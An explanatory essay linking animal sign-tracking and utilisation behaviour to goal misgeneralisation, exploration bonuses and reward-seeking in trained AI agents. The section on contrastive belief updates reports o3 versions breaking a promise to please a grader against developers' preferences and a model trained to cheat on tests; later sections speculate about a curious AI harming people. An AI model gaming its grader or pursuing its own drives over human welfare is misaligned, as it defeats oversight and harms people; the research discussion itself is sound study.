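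Learning also plays a part, since rats with long experience of the first object took longer to switch to another. Chisholm trained rats to press a bar for three seconds of current, and they pressed more when they had the relevant object to eat, drink from or gnaw. The act itself therefore seems rewarding, which could make a habit that began by accident persist.

A current excites every nerve fibre near the electrode, so it may have activated several circuits at once. Activating selected cells with light is more precise, but the results are still mixed. In *Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*, stimulated animals seemed hungry. They sometimes picked up a piece of cardboard, but each time they put it aside and ate a food pellet, and none of the nine later offered water drank it. But in *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate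 Sucrose's Palatability*, stimulating one type of cell made mice lick an empty spout if it was the nearest object.

Some stimulation may trigger the movements of eating without producing hunger or a general readiness to act. In *An amygdaloreticular pathway promotes motor programs of ingestion*, Lafferty, Wolcott and colleagues (2026) activated a pathway from the amygdala to the brainstem. Hungry mice then ate less than usual, because they chewed their bedding instead of going to their food. In a cage without bedding, they ate if the stimulation began beside a pellet. If it began further away, they licked the floor or raised empty paws to their mouths. The pathway's natural activity followed licking and did not depend on hunger or taste. The stimulated mice seem to have directed the movements of eating at whatever was closest.

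Checking whether an animal will skip a nearby object to reach a useful one is therefore a better test of hunger than checking whether it eats. The animals that put cardboard aside passed this test, but the mice that chewed their bedding did not.

### Chasing whatever comes into view

Other circuits make an animal go after objects at a distance. In *Medial preoptic circuit induces hunting-like actions to target objects and prey*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2018) stimulated a connection in mice from the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps control hunting and defence. The mice handled objects vigorously, chased moving ones, and killed crickets. They did this only when both eyes could see the target. The researchers then mounted an object on each mouse's head and timed the stimulation so that the mouse followed the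 object along a chosen route. According to the Nature Index summary, the mice ignored potential mates and food on the way.

Tan, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals*, found a similar effect when they stimulated a group of cells in the lateral hypothalamus. Male mice turned away from a female in heat to investigate an inanimate object, and lost their usual preference for edible objects. Well-fed mice killed and ate crickets, but dropped them as soon as the stimulating light went off.

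These cells also take part in ordinary hunting. They became more active when an untreated mouse touched a new object or bit a cricket, and less active once the mouse began to eat. Suppressing the cells made hungry mice lose interest in crickets. Artificial stimulation therefore seems to keep a normal signal on when it would otherwise have stopped.

The mice became more selective about what they chased when the researchers stimulated only the cells' connection to the periaqueductal grey. They rarely followed a table-tennis ball but eagerly chased moving food. However, they bit a cotton ball to pieces if they came across one.

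### Patients who use whatever they are handed

Even without stimulation, people can lose control over how they respond to objects. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used whatever he put within reach, and named this utilisation behaviour. Most people handed a glass for no apparent reason would ask what they were supposed to do with it. The review *Sense of agency in health and disease* describes a patient who puts on a pair of spectacles, then a second pair over the first. According to *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014), patients see no conflict between such acts and their intentions, and say they wanted to do them.

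Lhermitte's procedure has a weakness, because a patient may reasonably think that a doctor who hands over a glass wants to see it used. In *The origins of utilization behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) therefore left objects nearby without drawing attention to them and gave a patient other tasks to do. The patient still picked up and used the objects, most often in the short breaks between tasks.

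The timing fits a model that Shallice had developed with Donald Norman. Seeing a pair of scissors activates a routine for cutting, which competes with other routines for control of the hands. In familiar situations, the most active routine takes control. A supervisory system in the frontal lobes can strengthen or suppress routines to suit the person's goals. If this system fails, a demanding task may still keep the hands busy, but between tasks no other routine competes with the one for cutting.

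How often researchers find utilisation behaviour depends on how they test for it. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, added a third procedure, in which patients describe an everyday activity aloud and objects suddenly appear in front of them. Iaccarino and colleagues report a later study by the same group, which used all three procedures on 60 patients, 30 of them with frontal damage. Twelve of those 30 used the objects while describing an activity, three did so under Lhermitte's procedure, and nobody did when the objects were just lying nearby. Damage to the thalamus or the caudate, both deep in the brain, can also cause utilisation behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not show that the frontal lobes are damaged.

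### Pigs that would not put down a coin

Healthy animals can also become absorbed in an object, even when they lose food as a result. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they report that they kept meeting the same kind of failure after training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species.

A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food, but it was slow to let go of even one coin. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse even though it never earned food.

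Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and got one reward for every four or five coins. They worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food for the day.

The Brelands first suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier did not help. They concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards instinct. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs, so each animal had begun to treat the coin as food. Movement could also set off the instinctive act. Chickens that had learned to peck stationary plastic capsules off a slide behaved well until the capsules began to roll towards them. About a fifth of the chickens then dragged capsules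 into the cage and pounded them on the floor.

These are trainers' reports without control groups, and the Brelands picked their examples from a larger number of failures. But the failures were large and the animals lost food because of them, so careless observation is unlikely to explain the reports.

### The pull of a cue

Laboratory experiments suggest how a coin could come to attract an animal this way. When a light or lever regularly precedes food that arrives somewhere else, some animals approach and handle the cue (sign-tracking), while others go to where the food will appear (goal-tracking). A pig's coin was both a cue for food and a tool for getting it, so the pig may have been sign-tracking, and instinct may have determined what it did to the coin. This would also explain why hunger did not help. If the coin's attraction comes from the food, a hungrier pig finds both more attractive.

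Sign-tracking in the laboratory usually doesn't affect whether the animal gets food, because the food comes whatever the animal does. In some experiments, though, it keeps the animal from getting the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) models a procedure in which a lit key signals food but any peck at the key cancels it. Some pigeons keep pecking. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* describes an experiment in which a food cup moved away from newborn chicks when they approached it. The chicks had to walk away from the cup to get the food, and they struggled to learn this. People make a milder version of this mistake when a cue that predicts a reward prompts them to respond in a task that requires them to hold still.

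### Testing whether the outcome still matters

The check that normally prevents such behaviour is control by the current value of the outcome. An animal with this control knows what its action or a cue leads to, and consults how much it wants that now. The value of a cue $c$ is then

$$V_{\text{current}}(c) = \sum_o P(o \mid c)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid c)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ will follow and $U(o)$ is what the outcome is worth at the moment. An animal can also simply store a value for the cue and adjust it after each trial:

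$$V_{\text{stored}}(c) \leftarrow V_{\text{stored}}(c) + \alpha\left[r - V_{\text{stored}}(c)\right].$$

The two usually agree. To separate them, an experimenter devalues the outcome while the cue is absent, then presents the cue again. Suppose a lever always precedes sugar water worth 1, and the sugar water then becomes worthless. When the animal next sees the lever, the lever's current value is 0, but its stored value is still 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the stored value would take ten unrewarded trials to fall to 0.35. Experimenters therefore withhold the sugar water during this devaluation test. If the animal could taste it, even a stored value would soon fall, and the two kinds of control would look alike.

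Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, ran the test on 48 rats.

1. A lever slid out for eight seconds beside a flashing light, and sugar water then arrived in a separate receptacle. The rats did not have to press the lever.
2. Some rats drank sugar water in their home cages and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The others received the same drink and the same injection on different days, so they had no reason to connect the two.
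3. All the rats saw the lever again, but no sugar water came.

The rats that had learned to associate sugar water with illness went to the receptacle less, but they still approached the lever, even though it signalled sugar water they no longer wanted. When the researchers later offered them some, many drank none.

No rat in this experiment was a pure sign-tracker. The researchers split the group at its median, so many of the rats they labelled sign-trackers still went to the receptacle more than to the lever. Other experiments have found that sign-tracking responds to devaluation. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) suspected that the amount of training mattered. They also compared devaluation by illness with devaluation by satiety, in which rats ate their fill of either the pellets the lever signalled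 or, as a control for being full, ordinary chow.

| How the food lost its value | Training sessions | Goal-trackers | Sign-trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating their fill of it | 5 | Responded less | No clear change |
| Eating their fill of it | 17 | Responded less | Responded less |
| Illness | 17 | Responded less (tested together with intermediate rats) | No clear change |

Longer training made sign-trackers more sensitive to satiety. If practice had turned their response into a fixed habit, they should have become less sensitive. Keefer and colleagues point out that a rat that has just eaten its fill needs little or no inference, because its present state affects its response. After illness, the rat has to combine two memories formed in different places: that the lever means pellets, and that pellets made it sick.

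Sign-trackers can have both memories and still fail the test. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* reports that sign-trackers learned the link between food and illness as well as other rats did, but kept responding to a light that signalled the food. *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway Makes Sign-Tracking Sensitive* reports that silencing a connection between two brain regions made sign-tracking depend on the food's current value. The rats therefore had the knowledge available, but something in the intact brain kept it from controlling their response to the lever.

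### The agent that ran past the coin

An artificial agent can also learn to pursue a cue in place of the goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

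This failure did not require a faulty reward, unlike those caused by a badly chosen exploration bonus. The designers rewarded only the coin, but running to the right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour either behaviour. Putting the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Another of their agents resembles the Brelands' raccoon. It earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting more keys than it could use.

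Later the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost points, much as the pigeons pecked a key even though this lost them food.

A cue and a goal can also compete within one agent. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steered a simulated mouse through mazes. The network had been trained with cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was. The researchers found internal signals that tracked the cheese's position, and they could draw the mouse towards other places by altering those signals. This is similar to steering a live mouse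 with an object on its head, although the live mouse needed to see a real object, while the network's signals represented a location.

One remedy is to find the training levels that separate the goal from the cue and use them more often. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When levels that separate the goal from the cue were rare, these methods made the failure less likely but did not always prevent it. They cannot help if no such level is available.

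### Devaluing an agent's goal

Moving the coin shows what an agent pursues, but not whether it would stop if the coin became worthless. A test modelled on the rat experiments would go as follows.

1. Train the agent on ordinary levels until it reliably earns the reward.
2. Put it in a bare room with a coin, with no level to run through, and penalise it for touching the coin until it stays away.
3. Stop all further learning and return the agent to the original levels with the coin removed. Measure whether it still runs to the place where the coin used to be.

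Removing the coin matters because an agent that has learned only to avoid the sight of a coin might otherwise run the whole level and swerve at the last moment. A second agent should receive the same number of coins and penalties, but at separate times, like the rats that had the drink and the illness on different days. Without this comparison, an agent could appear to pass only because it had forgotten how to play by the end of the second stage.

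The two tests together distinguish agents that look alike in training:

| What controls the agent | Coin moved | Coin made worthless |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the level | Runs past the coin | Keeps running to the end |
| A stored value for approaching coins | Goes to the coin | Keeps going to where coins used to be |
| The coin's current value | Goes to the coin | Stops |

An agent in the second row has learned the right goal but still fails the devaluation test, so failing the test is not enough to show goal misgeneralisation.

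In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan ran devaluation tests on two simple simulated learners, one that planned ahead using the current value of outcomes and one that relied on stored values. The planner responded to devaluation at once, while the other kept acting as before until it had experienced the action's result again. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on an agent like the one in CoinRun. That agent would probably fail, because it learned a policy directly from its rewards and had no separate estimate of what a coin was worth.

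A designer could make the test easier by displaying the coin's value on the screen and varying it during training. This is closer to satiety than to illness, because the agent can see the value at the moment it acts. But the agent might learn only to stop when the display reads zero, which would not help if the coin lost its value for another reason.

For an agent based on a language model, the second stage could be a written message. Suppose the agent has learned to collect discount codes because a shop accepts them. Midway through a task, it reads a notice that the shop no longer accepts them. The notice gives no instruction about the codes. If the agent keeps collecting them, it has failed to connect what it read with what it was doing, as the sign-trackers failed to connect the illness with the lever. A direct order to stop collecting would be a weaker test, since the agent could obey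 it without considering what the codes were for.

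## Does an exploration bonus leave a drive behind?

A designer can devalue an exploration bonus completely by removing it, which usually happens when training ends. A starling's attraction to early news, by contrast, lasts for life. Most of the agents compared with animals so far were still receiving a bonus, so their behavior reveals little about a finished agent unless the bonus has effects that persist after it is removed.

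Suppose an agent earned a bonus for entering new rooms while it learned to find an exit. It might end up with no interest in novelty, because the bonus only helped it discover the exit and the task reward then taught it to go straight there. It might keep a habit of exploring, such as opening every door it passes, even when it knows the room behind it. Or it might have a lasting motive and go out of its way for anything new, finding another route if someone locks the usual door. An agent that explores only when it expects to learn something useful could be mistaken for one with this motive.

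To keep seeking novelty after the bonus ends, an agent must be able to distinguish new situations from familiar ones. A count-based bonus doesn't require this ability, because the training software keeps the visit counts and the agent normally never sees them. If the agent's policy depends only on the current view, its behavior can't depend on whether it was in the same room a minute ago. It can learn to approach the kinds of view that used to earn a bonus, but not to seek novelty as such. An agent with a memory, such as a language model that can read the record of its own actions, could at least distinguish new from old.

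### Offering novelty at a price

To find out what an exploration bonus leaves behind, an experimenter could train two groups of agents to the same standard on the task, one with a bonus and one without, then stop all learning. The experimenter would then add a side door on the way to the exit, and vary what is behind it and how much task reward an agent loses by visiting.

| What the bonus left | Familiar room | New room that may help with the task | New room that cannot help | The same useless room, opened by a lever |
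|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taste for novelty | Walks past | Walks past | Walks past | Walks past |
| A habit of opening doors | Enters | Enters | Enters | Walks past |
| Reasoning about what is useful | Walks past | Enters if the price is low | Walks past | Walks past |
| A lasting motive | Walks past | Enters if the price is low | Enters if the price is low | Pulls the lever and enters |

The agents need a chance to learn beforehand that the lever opens the room and that the room is useless. The group trained without a bonus is needed for comparison, since those agents may also open doors. As with the monkeys and their juice, the strength of the motive is how much more task reward an agent gives up for a new room than for a familiar one. If the bonus weight was 0.1 and the attraction survived at full strength, the agent should give up a task reward of up to 0.1 for a room that would have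 earned a bonus of 1.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have run this full comparison, but some experiments cover parts of it. Dupty and colleagues trained household agents with a penalty for repeats. The agents still repeated themselves less in unseen rooms after training ended, so an intrinsic reward can change behaviour even after the reward stops. But seeing more of a room also helped these agents find things, so they may have had a habit, a motive or a good strategy. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are ambiguous in the same way, because players win those games by exploring.

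Agents can also learn to explore without a bonus for it. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with memory on many short games with levers. In one version, one lever gave less reward than the others, but the size of its reward showed which lever was best in that game. After training, with its weights fixed, the network gave up a little reward to pull the informative lever once, then switched to the best one.

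That looks like reasoning about usefulness, but it could be a fixed routine of pulling the informative lever first. An experimenter could test this by training the network to recognise a light that sometimes marks the best lever, then turning the light on at the start of a game. A network following a routine would still pull the informative lever first, giving up reward for information it already had.

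Other evidence suggests that the effects of a bonus may persist after it is removed. Researchers who trained agents on several tasks in sequence found that goals learned early can persist and influence later ones. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned shortcuts, such as copying text, to score better on automatic measures. Some spread during further training or became harder to remove.

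### Why reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not automatically pursue the reward it was trained on. On his account, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. This works whether or not the agent has a concept of reward, so an agent can become very good at earning reward without having reward as its goal.

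Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but only under certain conditions, typically that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that if reward were guaranteed to become the target, a person's learning algorithm could make them become a drug addict. People can avoid this by never trying the drug, and an agent that skips part of its environment likewise never learns from the rewards there.

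What an agent learns from an exploration bonus therefore depends on what it was doing when the bonus arrived. If "go through doors" and "go where I have not been" both led to the bonus, training strengthens both, and the one the agent used more at the start may end up guiding its behavior. The agent that ran past the coin had learned the wrong one of two rules that both led to reward.

Turner's argument shows that a lasting motive is not inevitable. It does not show how likely one is.

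### Which traits spread during training

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, named after George Price. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models trained by reinforcement learning. In a simplified form,

$$\Delta \bar z \propto \operatorname{Cov}(z, R),$$

where $z$ is how strongly an answer displays a trait, $\bar z$ is its average and $R$ is the reward. The trait grows if answers that display it tend to earn more, even if the designers never meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, and their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in real training.

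If an agent either displays a trait or does not, and does so in a share $p$ of its attempts, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\left(R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}\right).$$

Suppose an agent takes a detour to a new room half the time when it has the chance. Each detour lowers task reward by 0.1 but earned 0.4 while the bonus lasted. The table shows the pressure on the detours, averaged over all attempts.

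| Stage of training | Attempts that offer something new | Net reward for a detour | Average pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | All | +0.3 | +0.075 |
| Without the bonus | All | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Without the bonus | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | −0.00025 |
| Without the bonus | None | – | 0 |

Further training on task reward removes the tendency to chase novelty only if the agent still meets new things and loses reward by chasing them. If the agent trains in a world it has already explored, the tendency can persist unnoticed through any amount of extra training and reappear in the first unfamiliar building. To prevent this, a designer would have to keep adding new rooms that hold no task reward after the bonus ends, even if the bonus was lowered gradually.

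The formula also implies that a trait the agent never displays cannot spread, since the covariance is then zero. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that reward can act only on the motives that an agent's exploration activates, where "motives" means internal features that guide behaviour, not felt desires. A bonus could therefore lead an agent to try a strategy it would otherwise never have used, and so change what it later pursues, without leaving a drive to seek novelty.

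*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence that this kind of accounting works in practice. The report predicts changes in a language model's behaviour from how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage it had under the reward. By the same reasoning, the reward itself should rise faster when a model's answers to the same problem earn more varied scores. With a constant fitted on one training run, the predicted reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

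The variety of training may determine whether a habit or a motive spreads. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 100 environments. A habit that works in one environment can be rewarded in only 100 attempts, while a rule that works everywhere can be rewarded in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward. In that model, a strategy that starts out very rare can still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough.

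Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

Neither work is about curiosity, but seeking novelty is such a strategy if every environment gives a novelty bonus. An agent trained with that bonus in a hundred different worlds should be more likely to acquire a general attraction to novelty than one trained in a single maze. This is a prediction from the theory, and the side-door experiment could test it.

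Trained traits can carry over to situations not used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models in traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, and the models improved on over 80% of more than 50 outside benchmarks. But the reward targeted those traits directly, whereas a taste for novelty would usually be a side effect of training.

### Changing what a model believes about its reward

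*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate two motives that produce the same behaviour in training. A model might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

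They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader wanted, whereas a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have persisted with either set of documents. In 14 coding tests about style, such as which quotation marks to use, the model tended to side with the grader more as training progressed, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. So it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

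Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. But reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

These results fit Turner's view that reward need not become the goal. They show that a model can learn to track what earns reward closely enough to act against its developers, but not that it wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other aim. In a discussion linked to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, someone who had examined o3's reasoning objected to calling o3 just a seeker of reward within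 each task and preferred "we can't tell what it is".

If the bonus left a model seeking reward, that would also be different from leaving it curious. A model that explored only for reward should stop once it believes that exploration isn't rewarded, while a curious model should continue. The same method could distinguish the two. After training a model with a bonus for original solutions, a researcher could teach one copy that graders value originality and another that they care only about correctness. If both copies kept choosing original solutions over correct ones, and models trained without the bonus did not, the bonus would have left a habit or a motive that no longer depended on reward.

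### Must an advanced agent be curious?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI modelled on the brain, expects designers to make agents curious and thinks this is bad for safety. His argument has three steps.

1. A reinforcement learning agent needs something like a curiosity drive to train successfully in a complex environment. Byrnes cites the exploration bonuses used in Montezuma's Revenge, and notes that animals much simpler than people also seem to be curious.
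2. Programmers will therefore write such a drive into the reward function of advanced agents.
3. An agent with that drive will sometimes satisfy it at the expense of things that people value.

In his example, an AI could save a man from a burning house but feels torn because it is also curious about what people do when they are on fire. Making the AI more capable would not resolve the conflict, because the conflict comes from what the AI wants.

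The evidence for the first step is good when task rewards are rare, but a bonus is not always necessary. In the four connected rooms, agents did better without one. The third step also requires the drive to remain active once the agent is capable enough to do harm. Byrnes himself thinks designers could plausibly switch curiosity off at that stage. People read boring books because they need the information, and a clever agent could similarly seek information it needs without being curious.

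Another participant in that discussion objected that an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose in the burning house. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned the queen's value by playing.

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, makes the more general case in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

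1. An agent with difficult goals has to learn a great deal, so it must do much of what curiosity makes people do, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense.
2. Different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. An agent can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death if it works out that it cannot fetch the coffee once a truck has hit it.
3. The need for curious behaviour therefore does not show that an agent will have a drive like ours, still less that it will value discovery for its own sake.

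Soares claims only that the usefulness of exploring does not prove an AI will develop something like a human drive. He does not rule out that it will.

One reader replied that this leaves out how an agent becomes clever enough to plan its own investigations. Byrnes's first step is that a curiosity drive adds to the reward signal while the agent is still learning. Soares can accept this, since a mature agent may not need the drive it needed as a beginner. The important question is whether the drive goes away as the agent matures. Turning off the bonus would ensure that it does only if the agent's motives depended on the bonus continuing.

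A longer reply suggests that some agents could do without curiosity even as beginners. A kitten has to play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's trained brain, whereas a robot can start with a copy of another robot's network. Robots trained in simulations that vary constantly can adapt to a real body within seconds. A group of robots could also explore without any of them being curious, if each acted as if one theory of the world were certainly true until it succeeded or failed, and all of them learned from the result. But the reply gives no measurements of whether such agents value information for its own sake, so it shows that there is an alternative, but not how training usually turns out.

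### Fixed models and agents that keep learning

Rewards no longer change a language model once it is released with fixed weights, so any taste for novelty left by training will neither fade nor grow. Within a conversation, the model can recognise that it has already tried something because the attempt is in the text, but the next conversation starts from the same point unless the model keeps notes. Its developers can therefore run the side-door test before release and expect the result to hold in similar situations.

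Byrnes's argument in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* is mainly about agents that have a reward function and keep learning as they run. He warns against extrapolating to them from language models, whose abilities he attributes overwhelmingly to imitation. The difference is smaller now that developers have expanded reinforcement learning for language models. The o3 results show that such training can change what a model responds to, even if imitation came first.

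An agent that keeps learning with its curiosity bonus on is the closest counterpart to an animal. The bonus keeps renewing the agent's drive, so the drive does not have to survive the end of training. The agent could pass every test before release and get stuck months later on the first source of endless novelty it meets. If the designers remove the bonus but keep training the agent on task reward, its taste for novelty should shrink wherever it reduces that reward. It could also grow back if new things often turned out to be useful.

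Byrnes points out that developers would have to keep pausing such an agent to study its changing desires, and might lose business to a less careful competitor.

### Would a maximally curious AI keep people around?

Some people see curiosity as a safeguard. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. The argument assumes that the AI would stay curious, that people would remain among the things it was curious about, and that it would satisfy that curiosity by letting them live.

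Soares disputes the last assumption, arguing that keeping people around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy curiosity. Suppose an AI could gain one unit of knowledge a year by watching a city, or three by using the same land and power for its own experiments. If it cares only about satisfying its curiosity, it will choose the experiments, however interesting the city is.

A defender could reply that a living city never runs out of novelty because people keep inventing things, while an experiment eventually yields its answer. That gives the AI a reason to keep some people, but not to treat them well, since a researcher may find mice fascinating and still operate on them. The AI would also find Byrnes's burning house interesting.

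The second assumption depends on what the AI finds interesting. Byrnes has argued that without an added drive to pay attention to people, a curious AI might spend forever studying the patterns produced by a simple mathematical rule, or the colours of pebbles. His opponent in that exchange thought that a drive to influence the future would direct the AI's attention to the world and the people in it. Being interested in people for that reason would hardly make the AI safer, and the opponent agreed that such a drive should never be an agent's only goal.

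Even the first assumption is in doubt. Designers could rely on curiosity as a safeguard only if they could deliberately instil a lasting motive and know that they had succeeded. An AI that asked questions about people out of habit, or because it believed its grader approved, would behave like a curious one in training but have no reason to protect anyone afterwards.
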